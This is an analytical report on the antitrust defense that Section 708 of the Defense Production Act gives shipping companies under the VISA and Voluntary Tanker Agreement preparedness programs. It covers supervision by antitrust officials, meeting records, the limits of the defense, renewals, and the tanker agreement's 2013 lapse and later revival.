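Suppose the military takes two of a carrier's five ships on the route from California to Guam. A rival could carry some of the stranded commercial containers and use the first carrier's chassis to move them at the port. The two companies might also stagger their sailings so that Guam still receives a ship every week. In normal times, the two main carriers on a route would risk an antitrust case if they agreed on who sails when.

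Carriers must do more than join VISA to get antitrust protection for an arrangement like this. They have to submit it to MARAD, labeled as a Carrier Coordination Agreement for which they want the antitrust defense. If MARAD approves and certifies the agreement, it sends it to the Attorney General, who must make the same finding on competition that VISA itself needs. MARAD is also supposed to coordinate with the Justice Department to speed up approval.

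Carriers can apply at any time, but they can put an approved agreement into effect only after USTRANSCOM activates a stage or the Defense Department asks for volunteers. In the Guam example, the companies could write and get approval for their agreement in peacetime but could not use it to share ships during an ordinary slump in trade. They can still cooperate in other lawful ways, but without the Section 708 defense.

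Carriers don't know which ships the military will take until a crisis begins, so beforehand they can describe their sharing arrangements only in general terms. Once they know the details, they need a written finding from the Attorney General while the ships are loading. An agreement with standard terms and blank schedules might solve this timing problem, if the Justice Department were willing to clear something so open-ended.

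It is unclear whether any carriers have obtained approval for a Carrier Coordination Agreement. MARAD's notices of nine advisory group meetings between 1998 and 2020 do not mention one, but this is weak evidence that none was approved, because the notices are short and approval follows a separate process. The Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, should be better evidence, because Section 708 requires the Attorney General to publish the finding there.

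Planners in the late 1990s expected teams of carriers to use these agreements to carry out concepts of operations. If no carriers have such an agreement, some of the sharing that justifies VISA's antitrust protection would still need clearance when a war began. The VTA has no equivalent provision and relies on its members' duty to lend each other tankers.

### Rules for meetings and records

In both forums, the co-chairs set the agenda for each meeting and are responsible for keeping to it. They must also notify the Attorney General and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of the time, place and nature of each meeting.

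MARAD must publish notice of an open meeting in the Federal Register reasonably far in advance. After a closed meeting, it has ten days to publish a notice there, which must explain why the meeting was closed. All members can attend open meetings, but the co-chairs can limit other meetings to the companies they need for a particular operation.

The rules on transcripts are less clear. One clause of VISA requires MARAD to record advisory group meetings and produce a full, verbatim transcript, with copies for the Attorney General, the FTC chair and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Another calls for a full and complete transcript "or other record" from the co-chairs. The stricter clause also covers sending out any voluntary agreement that results from the meeting, so its drafters may have meant it for meetings that create agreements. Together, the clauses leave officials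 some room to keep less than a verbatim record of ordinary planning. The VTA requires only a written summary or other record.

Members must also keep records about the agreement for five years, including minutes, transcripts, documents, other data and their communications with other companies in the industry. For example, a carrier would have to keep an email asking another carrier about spare terminal space for a VISA exercise. MARAD, USTRANSCOM, the Attorney General and the FTC chair can inspect and copy these records at reasonable times and with reasonable notice. This is probably the strongest control in either agreement because it covers communications outside meetings, but it depends on members keeping honest records and officials choosing to inspect them.

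The public can inspect the government's records under both agreements, except for three categories exempt under the Freedom of Information Act: classified information, information that another statute protects, and trade secrets or confidential commercial information. Officials must also withhold any data that members mark as confidential. There are good reasons for the exemptions, since war plans name ports that would interest an enemy, and publishing a carrier's spare capacity would reveal it to competitors, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. However, the exemptions cover most of what the forums discuss, so outsiders can learn who attended a meeting and its general subject, but seldom what the carriers told each other.

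VISA also requires MARAD to report to FEMA on the agreement's status and use. The VTA has no such clause, although its members agree to follow FEMA's regulations on voluntary agreements.

### The tanker agreement has stronger supervision

The 2022 VTA gives antitrust officials a larger role than the 2024 VISA does, even though the two texts share much of their wording and MARAD revised the VTA partly to make it consistent with VISA.

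| | VISA (2024) | VTA (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to antitrust officials | Time, place and nature of each meeting | The same, plus the proposed agenda |
| Attendance by antitrust officials | No specific clause; co-chairs may invite others | May attend any committee meeting |
| Review of proposed actions | No clause | Officials may ask for and review any proposed action |
| Warnings | No clause | Officials who see a problem must warn the committee promptly |
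| Direct exchange of sensitive data | No clause | Only when necessary, with close supervision and safeguards |
| Meeting record | Verbatim transcript under one clause, "or other record" under another | Written summary or other record |

The main antitrust risk is that competitors will share sensitive information, and the VTA has a rule to limit this. Officials will generally not ask members to share competitively sensitive information with each other. When direct sharing is necessary, the co-chairs must supervise it closely and restrict how companies use and pass on one another's data. A tanker company can therefore tell MARAD which of its charters end in March without telling its competitors. The VISA co-chairs could run meetings the same way, but the agreement's text does not require them to.

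The VTA also requires a Justice Department or FTC representative who thinks an action falls outside the Defense Production Act's protections to warn the committee as soon as the problem is clear. The co-chairs can ask the Attorney General's office for an opinion on whether an action is legal. These clauses help the companies as well as their customers, because a member that hears a warning can stop before it does anything it might have to defend in court.

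Antitrust officials have real powers under VISA too. They receive notice of meetings, can obtain the transcripts and can inspect members' files, and the Attorney General can rewrite the agreement. But apart from the notice, these powers mostly help officials find a problem after it has happened. If carriers discuss freight rates, an official who reads the transcript a month later can only decide whether to investigate, when a lawyer in the room could have stopped the conversation.

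The VTA has stronger text than VISA but covers by far the smaller program. MARAD published the VISA text two years after the VTA text, so it had the newer wording available. VISA does have the stricter rule on transcripts, at least in one of its two clauses, and a good transcript is more useful when nobody from the Justice Department attended.

### How the rules have worked in practice

MARAD and USTRANSCOM have sometimes discussed VISA in public. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)* (1997) describes an open meeting they held in June 1997, mainly for tug and barge operators, but does not call it a session of the advisory group. The nine advisory group meetings in MARAD's notices from 1998 to 2020 were all by invitation only, usually because attendees needed a security clearance.

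Some of these meetings dealt with operations already under way. In June 1999, carriers joined a 90-minute video conference on NATO's air campaign over Kosovo and the relief effort in the Balkans (Maritime Administration, *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)/Joint Planning Advisory Group (JPAG)*, 1999). In January 2004, they received updates on intelligence and on moving forces out and back (Maritime Administration, *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)/Joint Planning Advisory Group (JPAG)*, 2004).

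Other meetings dealt with possible future operations. The March 2006 session covered a military operations plan and how carriers' capacity could support it, according to the Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)/Joint Planning Advisory Group (JPAG)* (2006). In June 2015, officials presented the Defense Department's most demanding scenario to carriers, dockworkers' representatives and staff from ports that the military relies on. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement/Joint Planning Advisory Group Table Top Exercise* (2015) lists mariner availability among the topics. The last of the nine, in January 2020, included discussion of planning assumptions for possible deployments, according to the Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement/Joint Planning Advisory Group Meeting* (2020).

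| Meeting | Member companies present | Publication of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| February 10–12, 1998 | Not stated | 11 days before |
| June 9, 1999 | 12 of 35 | 14 days after |
| December 9–11, 2002 | 22 of 52 | 19 days after |
| January 8–9, 2004 | 21 of 57 | 17 days after |
| March 28, 2006 | 19 of 52 | 44 days after |
| July 26–27, 2006 | 17 of 52 | 32 days after |
| August 21–24, 2007 | 18 of 52 | 28 days after |
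| June 2–3, 2015 | Not stated | 28 days after |
| January 14, 2020 | Not stated | 10 days after |

The group met more than these nine times. It was supposed to meet every quarter in the late 1990s, and the 1998 notice mentions further sessions planned for that April and June. How often it has met since 2020 is unclear.

Of the eight notices published after a meeting, only the one from 2020 appeared within ten days. This count may overstate the problem. The older meetings took place under earlier versions of VISA, which may have set a different limit, and MARAD may have published separate notices sooner. In 1998, for instance, it announced the meeting in advance and promised a synopsis afterward. Still, 44 days is a long wait for a notice that may be the public's first sign that rival carriers have met.

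Where MARAD gave attendance figures, between a third and just over two fifths of the member companies took part. The same companies tended to return, and fifteen attended all three meetings in 2006 and 2007, including Maersk Line, Limited and three companies with American President Lines or APL in their names. If affiliates are counted together, the regular group was smaller than the attendance figures suggest. A small, stable group can plan efficiently, especially when everyone needs a clearance. But competitors who meet repeatedly can also learn about each other's fleets, which is a good reason to have an antitrust lawyer present.

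There is little sign that the Justice Department or the FTC attended the meetings. None of the eight notices published after a meeting lists either agency as attending, although several name the other agencies in detail. Only the 2020 notice confirms that MARAD had told both of them about the meeting beforehand. Officials may have told them every time without mentioning it in the notices, and either agency could have read the transcripts later.

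The notices also record no objections from antitrust officials, but MARAD writes them to report that a meeting happened, so they would be unlikely to include any. Readers therefore cannot tell from the notices whether antitrust officials found nothing wrong, raised concerns privately or paid little attention. A transcript or a letter from the Justice Department would be better evidence, but transcripts of classified meetings are largely exempt from disclosure.

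Even less is known about how the tanker committee has worked under its new rules. When a commenter asked how many carriers had to enroll before the committee could meet, MARAD replied in 2022 that it expected to convene the committee as soon as practicable, but gave no minimum. It is unclear how often the committee has met since then or whether antitrust officials have used their right to attend.

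## What does the antitrust defense protect, and where does it stop?

A carrier that joins VISA or the VTA can still be sued or prosecuted for what it does under the agreement. Section 708(j) gives the carrier a defense, which it has to raise in court and prove. Immunity from suit would spare it most of the case, but with a defense it may have to hand over documents, let opposing lawyers question its staff under oath and pay lawyers for years before it learns whether the defense works. It could win sooner if nobody disputes the important facts.

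The Defense Production Act, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, creates no antitrust immunity or defense beyond what Section 708(j) specifically provides, and that subsection provides only a defense. Official descriptions are often less exact. The FTC calls the protection a "limited antitrust exemption," and the federal rules on these agreements, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981), refer to "antitrust immunity."

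Companies used to have more protection than the current defense gives them. *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements* (Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020), a client alert from the law firm White & Case, traces the change. In 1950, Congress gave companies immunity for anything they did at the President's request under a voluntary agreement. In 1975, it replaced the immunity with a defense that required companies to prove they had acted in good faith. It dropped the good-faith requirement in 1991, after a House report criticized it as vague and unreasonably difficult to meet.

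According to the alert, the present defense is stronger than the 1975 version. In a 1991 law, the U.S. Congress reduced what a company must prove about its motives, but it also made the defense depend on the government having actively supervised the agreement, a condition companies cannot meet by themselves.

### What a defendant has to prove

A company using the defense for something it did under an approved agreement must show that it:

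- acted to carry out the agreement, or a plan of action under it
- did something that the agreement or plan specified, or that fell within its scope
- complied with Section 708 and the government's rules on voluntary agreements
- followed the terms of the agreement or plan

The President, or an official with delegated power, must also have authorized and actively supervised the agreement. The company probably has to prove this too, because Section 708 requires whoever raises the defense to prove its elements. The section does not set a standard of proof, so courts would probably use the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not." They might use it in criminal cases as well, as the Supreme Court did in *Dixon v. United States* (2006), where the defendant claimed duress.

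If a company can't prove the defense, its opponent still has to prove a violation, and many joint arrangements are legal under the rule of reason. The defense matters most for conduct that would otherwise be illegal per se. In a civil case, each company in a conspiracy can be liable for three times the damage the whole group caused. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to let a company that pays recover a share from the others.

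Companies helping to develop an agreement do not have to meet the scope test, since there is no approved text yet. But the government must have initiated the agreement. If carriers met on their own to draft a proposal for MARAD, they would have to rely on other law, such as the protection courts give to lobbying.

Companies can easily overlook the duty to comply with the rules. The sponsoring agency must initiate or approve in advance every meeting held to carry out an agreement, and a federal employee must attend. A carrier that calls a follow-up meeting with two rivals without that approval therefore breaks the rules, even if they discuss only the war plan. A company that meets alone with MARAD to hand over information need not follow these meeting procedures, provided that copies go promptly to the Attorney General, the FTC chair and the head of FEMA. This is a safer way to report sensitive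 capacity figures.

The rules let antitrust officials attend any meeting and require the sponsor to send those officials the agenda beforehand. VISA's text has neither clause, but the rules' requirements count as part of every agreement.

It is less clear what happens to the defense when the government breaks the rules. Since 1981, the rules have set a ten-day limit for publishing notice of a closed meeting, so MARAD may have published most of its VISA notices late. A carrier would have a good answer if a plaintiff raised this, because the statutory test is whether the company complied, and publishing notices is MARAD's job. But the plaintiff could cite the delays as evidence of weak supervision.

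### Acts meant to violate antitrust law

A company that proves all the elements of the defense still loses it if its opponent shows that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws." The statute puts the burden of showing that purpose on the plaintiff or prosecutor, although the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) lists its absence among the things a company must show.

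Toto and colleagues found little guidance on this exception. They suggest that it might apply only to acts that fell outside the approved agreement and whose sole purpose was to violate the law. This reading is hard to accept because the word "solely" is not in the statute, and the exception would add nothing if it covered only acts outside the agreement, which get no defense anyway.

The exception makes more sense as a limit on acts that look proper. Suppose USTRANSCOM asks carriers at a planning meeting how many ships they could release from the Pacific. One answers "four," which is within the scope of VISA, but it wants to signal to its rivals that it will cut commercial sailings if they do the same. The exception would apply, although the plaintiff would struggle to prove the carrier's purpose, because an honest carrier might have given the same answer. Courts would also have to decide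 whether the plaintiff must show that the carrier knew its plan was illegal, and how to treat a carrier with mixed motives.

### VISA and the VTA set different tests

Both agreements restate the defense in their own words, and the differences could matter in court.

| | VISA (2024) | VTA (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the agreement | The action was within its scope | The action was within its scope, at the direction of USTRANSCOM or MARAD, and with their appropriate oversight and approval |
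| Compliance with the Act and rules | "Complied" | "Fully complied" |
| State antitrust law | Covers states, territories and the District of Columbia | No mention |
| Breach-of-contract defense | Has a clause | No clause |

The most important difference is that the VTA requires officials' direction, oversight and approval. Suppose two tanker companies learn at a committee meeting that one could lend the other a ship, and they arrange the loan without waiting for MARAD to request it. The loan might serve the agreement's aims, but the companies could not show that officials had directed or approved it. Under VISA, carriers in an official meeting could compare their terminal space without proving that an official had told them to, as long as the comparison was part of the group's planning work.

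FEMA's 2020 draft agreement on medical supplies for the pandemic had a similar limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the draft offered the defense only for acts that a FEMA official had overseen and approved.

A tanker company could object that Section 708(j) does not require officials to direct each action, and that an agency cannot add conditions to a defense that Congress has defined. The likely reply is that the statute requires participants to follow the agreement's terms, and that the Attorney General cleared the VTA with this requirement in it. The reply seems stronger, so a prudent company would get the instruction in writing.

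VISA members may also need closer supervision than the agreement's text suggests, because the statute requires active supervision of both agreements. Courts use the same phrase when private companies claim protection from antitrust law because a state regulates them. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the Supreme Court held that state officials must have and use the power to review particular anticompetitive acts. If courts read Section 708 the same way, general oversight of VISA might not be enough. However, the section refers to supervision of the agreement as a whole, which may be easier to show.

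The 1975 statute required full compliance, but in 1991 Congress changed "fully complied" to "complied." A VISA member could argue that it should keep the defense despite a minor slip, such as one missing email. The VTA's older wording, "fully complied," makes that argument harder for a tanker company.

### The defense in three situations

Suppose a war plan needs space for 6,000 TEU a week. At an official VISA planning meeting, three carriers say they could pool 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 TEU, and they discuss which ports to use. The defense should cover this conversation because identifying commercial capacity is one of the planning group's tasks, officials set the agenda, and the transcript would help the carriers prove what they discussed. A similar conversation under the VTA would be covered only if officials had also requested the exchange and supervised it closely.

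The protection does not extend to everything the carriers later do with the information. A company can usually set its own prices lawfully, but if one carrier raised its commercial rates the next month and its rivals followed, a plaintiff might claim that they had reached an unspoken agreement. The defense would not cover such an agreement. Section 708(j) does not prevent the plaintiff from using the meeting as evidence, although much of the transcript might be classified.

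Suppose a war begins and USTRANSCOM takes ships from two carriers on the route between California and Guam. To keep the island supplied, the carriers combine their remaining sailings without an approved Carrier Coordination Agreement. They have no Section 708 defense for the arrangement, even though VISA is active and the arrangement helps both the military and civilian customers. The Maritime Administration's VISA text expressly withholds the defense from coordination outside an approved agreement. If the Attorney General cleared the arrangement three weeks later, the first three weeks would remain uncovered, because an agreement cannot take effect before it is cleared.

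The sharing might still be lawful. If one carrier bought space on the other's ship, and each kept its own customers and prices, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and could well approve the arrangement. But if the carriers also agreed which customers each would serve, a plaintiff could call that agreement a division of the market, which is illegal per se.

The defense clearly does not protect carriers that leave an official meeting and agree over dinner what to charge commercial customers for the next year. They are not carrying out VISA, even if the military recently asked them to cooperate. They would still have no defense if they had made the deal in the meeting room while an official sat silently, because commercial rates are outside VISA's scope.

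### Agreements filed with the Federal Maritime Commission

Ocean carriers also share ships in peacetime, under commercial vessel-sharing agreements that they file with the commission for U.S. foreign trade. Several lines might run a weekly service together, each entitled to part of the space on every ship, while still competing for cargo.

The Shipping Act exempts these agreements without requiring a military need, a sponsoring agency or a finding by the Attorney General. A filed agreement normally takes effect after 45 days, though the commission can ask a court to block one that is likely to reduce service or raise costs unreasonably. Common carriers can even file agreements on rates. The exemption would not cover the secret deal over dinner, because nobody filed it, or the two carriers on the Guam route, because trade between the mainland and Guam is domestic.

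VISA lets a member meet its commitment with space on another company's ship under a vessel-sharing agreement, including a foreign ship where cargo laws allow it. USTRANSCOM and MARAD must agree to the substitution. The member must show that it has adequate control over the space, and it remains responsible to the Defense Department for the cargo.

Using a commercial agreement in this way does not bring it under Section 708, so carriers that also want that section's defense need a Carrier Coordination Agreement. In a sudden crisis, a vessel-sharing agreement already in effect may be more useful, because the carriers would not have to wait for the Justice Department. The government has also promised to support VISA-related filings with the commission where appropriate.

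### After a member leaves or the agreement ends

A company that leaves VISA or the VTA keeps the defense for what it did as a member and for work it must still finish. For example, a carrier that gives notice while its ships are halfway through a military mission would still have the defense for completing its part under VISA, but not for joining in new planning. FEMA's draft pandemic agreement, by contrast, offered no defense for anything a company did after withdrawing.

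Members' antitrust protection is less secure if the government terminates the whole agreement. Both texts preserve the defense for obligations that members have already taken on. But the federal rules deny protection to any act after termination and void any agreement term that conflicts with them. A carrier that finished a shared voyage a week after VISA ended might therefore have no defense for what it did in that week.

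Officials could avoid the conflict by choosing a termination date that gives members time to finish existing obligations. This is consistent with the Maritime Administration text of the VTA, under which no termination "will be accomplished in a way" that removes the defense for those obligations. If officials ended an agreement with immediate effect, members would have reason to stop coordinating at once and perform their military contracts separately.

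When an agreement is modified, the rules continue the defense for acts within the scope of the revised agreement. Both agreements also provide that the defense continues for obligations already incurred. If the Attorney General removed terminal sharing from VISA, the defense would not cover any new sharing. Carriers could argue that it still covered sharing they had already promised, but the rules contain no exception for it.

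### Broken contracts with other customers

A carrier that sends its ships to war might break its contracts with civilian customers. Section 708(o) provides a separate defense to breach-of-contract claims if the carrier shows that the breach resulted predominantly from action it took during an emergency to carry out an approved voluntary agreement. The carrier must still limit the customer's losses as far as possible.

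Suppose a carrier has contracted to bring a Honolulu retailer 100 containers a week, and a VISA activation takes the ship. The carrier can use the defense, but it can't simply abandon the retailer. It might put 40 containers on its next sailing and look for space on a competitor's ship for the other 60. Buying that space in an ordinary transaction is usually lawful. A broader arrangement with the competitor could require a Carrier Coordination Agreement, so the duty to protect customers can again expose the carrier to antitrust risk.

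The word "predominantly" matters too. If the ship was already in dry dock with a broken engine when the activation came, the retailer could argue that the engine caused the breach. The retailer might also object if the carrier had volunteered the ship before any stage was active. The carrier could reasonably reply that VISA provides for volunteers, but the retailer could argue that the carrier had chosen to break its contract for a better-paying customer.

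VISA's contract clause extends the defense to action taken "in imminent anticipation of an emergency." These words would help a carrier that moved its ships a week before the fighting started, but they are not in the statute. A court might accept them as a sensible reading of the statute's phrase "during an emergency," or decide that MARAD cannot expand a defense that Congress wrote. The VTA has no contract clause, but its members can still use the defense because the statute gives it to anyone carrying out an approved agreement.

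Section 708(o) applies to actions in federal and state courts. Many ship charters require arbitration in London, where a carrier would probably have to rely on the wording of its contract. A war clause or a clause on government orders could protect the carrier better than the statute.

### Claims under other laws

The antitrust defense applies to claims under federal antitrust law and "any similar law of any State." It is unclear whether that includes state consumer-protection claims, which plaintiffs often add to antitrust suits. For example, if shoppers in Hawaii paid more for groceries after carriers combined their sailings, they might sue the carriers for unfair business practices.

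The Congressional Research Service thought the defense probably would not cover consumer protection claims. Section 708's definition of antitrust law includes the federal ban on unfair methods of competition but omits the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, on which consumer protection is based. Toto and colleagues argued that the defense should cover any claim that merely substitutes for an antitrust claim, since the protection would otherwise be easy to evade. They also argued that federal law should override state claims that interfere with the Act. The narrower reading fits the statute's wording better, but the argument about federal law has some force where a state claim would punish the very conduct the Attorney General had cleared.

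The defense does not extend to foreign law, which matters for container lines that serve Europe and Asia and for U.S. carriers with foreign parent companies. European Union competition law, for example, can apply to an agreement that restricts competition in the Union even if the companies made it in the United States. Foreign authorities might choose not to challenge planning for an allied military operation. If they did challenge it, the companies would struggle to argue that the U.S. government had forced them to take part, because the agreements are voluntary.

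### No published court decision

According to a 2026 law-firm article on Mondaq, a website that carries articles by professional firms, no published decision clarifies the protection under Section 708, and its outer boundaries are "somewhat ambiguous." The earlier legal analyses are consistent with this, since Toto and colleagues and the Congressional Research Service both illustrated the dispute over state claims with drug-company cases that did not involve Section 708. Their choice of cases is weaker evidence than a full search of the case law, and unpublished rulings or settlements could exist.

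The lack of decisions does not show that the defense is strong. The agreements may have kept companies within the law, or members may seldom have done anything worth suing over. Closed meetings also make it harder for customers to discover a violation. The Justice Department's record gives little guidance either. A Mondaq article found no reports of the Attorney General rejecting a proposed agreement, and suggests that agencies probably settle their differences before the formal decision.

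Courts have not decided how closely officials must supervise an agreement, whether a small breach of the rules forfeits the defense, or what counts as acting with the purpose of violating the law. The Voluntary Tanker Agreement lets officials ask the Justice Department whether a particular action is legal, which could settle some doubts in advance. A favorable opinion would make prosecution unlikely, but a private plaintiff could still sue, and the judge would not have to agree with the department.

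## How are the agreements renewed, and why did one of them lapse?

An agreement made under Section 708 expires after five years. To extend it for another five, MARAD and the Justice Department have to repeat the findings they made at the start.

To renew an agreement, MARAD must again find that there may be a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs, and certify that the agreement is necessary. The Justice Department, after consulting the FTC, must again find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the agreement's purpose.

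The Maritime Administration can easily make the threat finding without a war or crisis, because a possible threat is enough, and that threat can be to preparedness programs. The sentence recording the finding barely changed between the agency's September 2005 and 2024 VISA texts, and no country or conflict is named in either version. An agreement meant to be ready before a threat is clear probably needs a standard this easy to meet. But such a standard puts almost no limit on how long the agreement can continue.

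The competition finding is stricter as written. To apply it seriously to VISA, the Justice Department would have to ask, for instance, whether the carriers need to meet, or whether USTRANSCOM could do nearly as well by collecting each carrier's capacity privately and writing the shipping plan itself.

### VISA's renewals

The first full VISA text, from February 1997, ran for two years, which was then the legal limit. MARAD has since said that VISA was extended every two years until the law changed in 2009, but the renewals with known publication dates came at less regular intervals.

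| Notice published | Previous term ended | New term ends |
|---|---|---|
| February 20, 2001 | February 13, 2001 | February 13, 2003 |
| March 16, 2005 | February 2005 (inferred) | September 30, 2005 |
| September 23, 2005 | September 30, 2005 | October 1, 2007 |
| November 7, 2007 | October 1, 2007 | October 2009 (inferred) |
| March 24, 2010 | October 2009 (inferred) | October 1, 2011, later treated as October 1, 2014 |
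| October 29, 2014 | October 1, 2014 | October 1, 2019 |
| September 30, 2019 | October 1, 2019 | October 1, 2024 |
| October 18, 2024 | October 1, 2024 | October 1, 2029 |

In March 2005 the Maritime Administration (MARAD) extended VISA by only about half a year. It was probably waiting for October 1, when a new round of Maritime Security Program subsidies was due to begin under the Maritime Security Act of 2003. That September it amended VISA to meet the Act's requirements for an emergency preparedness agreement. Subsidized operators have to join such an agreement and make their ships and services available in a war or national emergency, or whenever the Secretary of Defense decides that national security or a contingency operation requires it. Without VISA, the subsidized dry-cargo operators would have had no such agreement to join, so MARAD had a strong reason to keep it in force.

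Congress lengthened the term of voluntary agreements from two years to five, effective September 30, 2009. The Maritime Administration did not apply the change at first. Its March 2010 notice extended VISA only to October 1, 2011, and still described a two-year cycle. By 2014 the agency had decided that the new law extended the 2010 approval to October 1, 2014. It appears to have counted five years from the end of the old term in 2009, not from the date of the notice.

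The longer term saves paperwork, but officials review the agreement less often. VISA has gone through three renewals since 2010, whereas the old rule would have required about seven.

Six of the eight notices in the table appeared after the previous term had ended, if the inferred dates are right. The delay was a week in 2001, four weeks in 2014 and probably almost six months in 2010. This could matter in court, because Section 708 calls for officials to make and publish their findings immediately before an agreement expires. In 2024 the Justice Department signed its finding five days before VISA was due to expire and published it one day after. A plaintiff suing over carriers' conduct that October could argue that VISA had already lapsed. The carriers could reply that the department had decided in time and that they did not control the publication date. The carriers' argument seems better,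 but MARAD could avoid the dispute by starting the renewal a month earlier.

### What changed in 2024

The Maritime Administration's (MARAD's) 2019 notice extended the 2014 text without rewriting it. The 2024 notice replaced that text and described the changes mostly as updates and clarifications. It added vessel eligibility rules that MARAD had first published in January 2018, so the agreement had been out of date on eligibility for more than six years. It also updated the rules on Jones Act waivers to reflect changes Congress made in 2021 and 2022.

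The new definition of "contingency" could have larger effects. The Maritime Administration's 2014 definition included approved military action in response to natural disasters and terrorism, whether or not anyone had declared a war or national emergency. The 2024 definition covers only military operations that the Secretary of Defense designates as contingency operations or that become contingency operations by law.

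If a hurricane closed the port of San Juan and the military shipped in relief supplies, carriers would have had a good case under the 2014 wording that this was a contingency. An approved Carrier Coordination Agreement could then have covered how they shared ships and terminals. Under the 2024 wording, they would need the Secretary's designation or an event that triggers the legal definition, such as certain call-ups of reservists during a national emergency. MARAD's notice does not mention this narrowing. The 2022 VTA still has the broader definition, so a tanker company might be able to plan for the hurricane under its agreement when a container line could not.

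MARAD also deleted a definition that planners had used to calculate how much cargo a carrier's fleet could move over time. Planners multiplied a ship's outbound capacity by the frequency of its voyages and halved the result. The contingency contracts may still set out a method, but VISA's definitions no longer include one.

### How the tanker agreement lapsed

The VTA has a much patchier history. In July 2007 the Maritime Administration proposed to replace the agreement's text, last published in August 1983. If the two-year limit applied throughout, the 1983 text would have needed about a dozen renewals by then, and it is unclear whether they were made.

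The Maritime Administration (MARAD) sent the 2007 draft to U.S. companies that owned, operated or chartered tankers, ocean-going tugs and tank barges, and held a public meeting that August. Nobody asked for changes. The Justice Department published its finding on August 8, 2008, and MARAD issued the final text, unchanged, on September 4.

The text still limited the antitrust defense to acts taken "in good faith," a condition Congress had dropped in 1991. If this was a mistake, nobody corrected it during MARAD's drafting, a public meeting or the Justice Department's review.

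The 2008 text of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement expired in 2013, according to the Maritime Administration's notice of November 2022. For nine years, tanker companies had no agreement that gave them an antitrust defense for planning together, though the military could still charter tankers from each company separately. The notice does not explain the lapse, so the reasons have to be inferred.

Low demand is one likely reason the VTA lapsed. Military planners expected to charter foreign tankers in a crisis, and MARAD's 2012 list showed only two ships in the VTA, which left a joint planning committee little to plan. The silence at the 2007 meeting also suggests owners had little interest in the agreement.

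MARAD may also have overlooked the expiry date. Under the 2008 text, a company's participation lasted until someone terminated it, and the clause on duration gave no date. The time limit was two years when MARAD published the text and rose to five only in 2009. An official checking the agreement for a deadline could easily have missed it, whereas VISA's notices gave the expiry date in the first sentence. At the time, the Office of Sealift Support was responsible for VISA and renewed it regularly, while the Office of Emergency Preparedness was the contact for the VTA.

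The two agreements also had different ties to federal subsidies. The 2008 VTA required operators to enroll any tankers they had that were in the Maritime Security Program, but that program mainly supports dry-cargo ships. Ending the VTA would have affected few operators, whereas letting VISA expire would have disrupted most of the subsidized fleet.

There is no sign that the Justice Department hindered the VTA's renewal. It had cleared the agreement in 2008, and VISA continued through the same period. The most plausible explanation is that the VTA mattered too little for anyone to make sure it was renewed.

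### How MARAD revived it

The Maritime Administration (MARAD) began again by publishing *Renewal of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement Program; Agreement Development Proposal* on November 1, 2019. It gave the public a month to comment and held a hearing by teleconference on August 18, 2020. The Justice Department approved the agreement on September 21, 2022, and published its finding on October 6. MARAD published the final text on November 7, three years after the draft, whereas the 2007 revision had taken thirteen months.

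The Tanker Security Program can explain only part of the revival, because MARAD published its draft more than a year before Congress created the program in a law enacted in January 2021. The draft referred to the older Maritime Security Program. MARAD must have had another reason to start, perhaps the concern about Russia and China in the 2018 defense strategy.

The new subsidy better explains why MARAD finished the agreement. Subsidized tanker operators had to join an emergency preparedness agreement, but no such agreement for tankers was in force. MARAD replaced references to the old program with references to the new one in the final text. The pandemic and the need to rewrite the draft to fit the 2021 law may also explain some of the delay.

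MARAD received six sets of comments. Three came from the shipping companies Crowley, Schuyler Line Navigation and Maersk Line, Limited. A fourth came from American Waterway Operators, which represents the tug and barge industry. The other two came from Jonathan Kaskin of the Navy League, a group that promotes sea power, and Timothy Boemecke of USTRANSCOM. Nobody commented on behalf of the refiners and fuel buyers who might pay more if tanker owners coordinated.

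| Request | MARAD's answer |
|---|---|
| Offer members government cargo in peacetime | Yes, through priority in contracting |
| Promise members the first opportunity to meet military needs | Yes, with wording based on VISA |
| Have the planning committee identify useful defense equipment for tankers | Yes |
| Give the Navy its own seat on the committee | No, because Military Sealift Command already represents it |
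| Admit only tankers in international trade | No, because the military needs as much U.S.-flag tonnage as possible |
| Give Jones Act tankers extra priority for cargo | No, though agencies that award contracts may do so |
| Let MARAD or Military Sealift Command set the market rate | No, because USTRANSCOM does the chartering |

MARAD accepted requests that made membership more attractive or gave the committee more to do, but it refused to favor one group of tankers over another.

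The final text added two provisions that were not among these requests but are the most important changes for competition. One makes the antitrust defense depend on officials' direction, oversight and approval, a condition absent from the 2019 draft. The other is the section on the supervisory role of the Justice Department and the FTC.

MARAD said it revised the VTA in response to the public comments and to make it consistent with VISA. But it did not describe any commenter asking for these safeguards, and VISA does not contain them. They most likely came from the Justice Department or the FTC, which were reviewing the agreement at the time. FEMA's 2020 pandemic agreement had a similar condition on the defense, so the antitrust agencies may have had a model to follow.

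### How searching is the Justice Department's review?

The published findings contain almost none of the Department of Justice's reasoning. The department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2022) repeats the statutory test and states that the VTA meets it. It does not discuss the tanker market, the number of likely members, the information they would share or any alternative the department considered. The department's notice of the same title for FEMA's pandemic agreement uses the same formula.

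The 2024 finding on VISA looks copied from the tanker finding. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2024) describes VISA's members as agreeing "to make tankers available," although VISA covers dry cargo. The same sentence appears in the 2022 notice about the VTA. Both notices are also missing a word at the same point in their opening sentence.

The review may have been careful despite the errors. Section 708 requires the department to publish its finding but not its reasons, and a junior lawyer may have adapted an old notice after colleagues had studied the agreement closely. If the safeguards added to the VTA did come from the antitrust agencies, they are better evidence of scrutiny. They suggest that the department negotiates the text in private and publishes a standard notice once it is satisfied.

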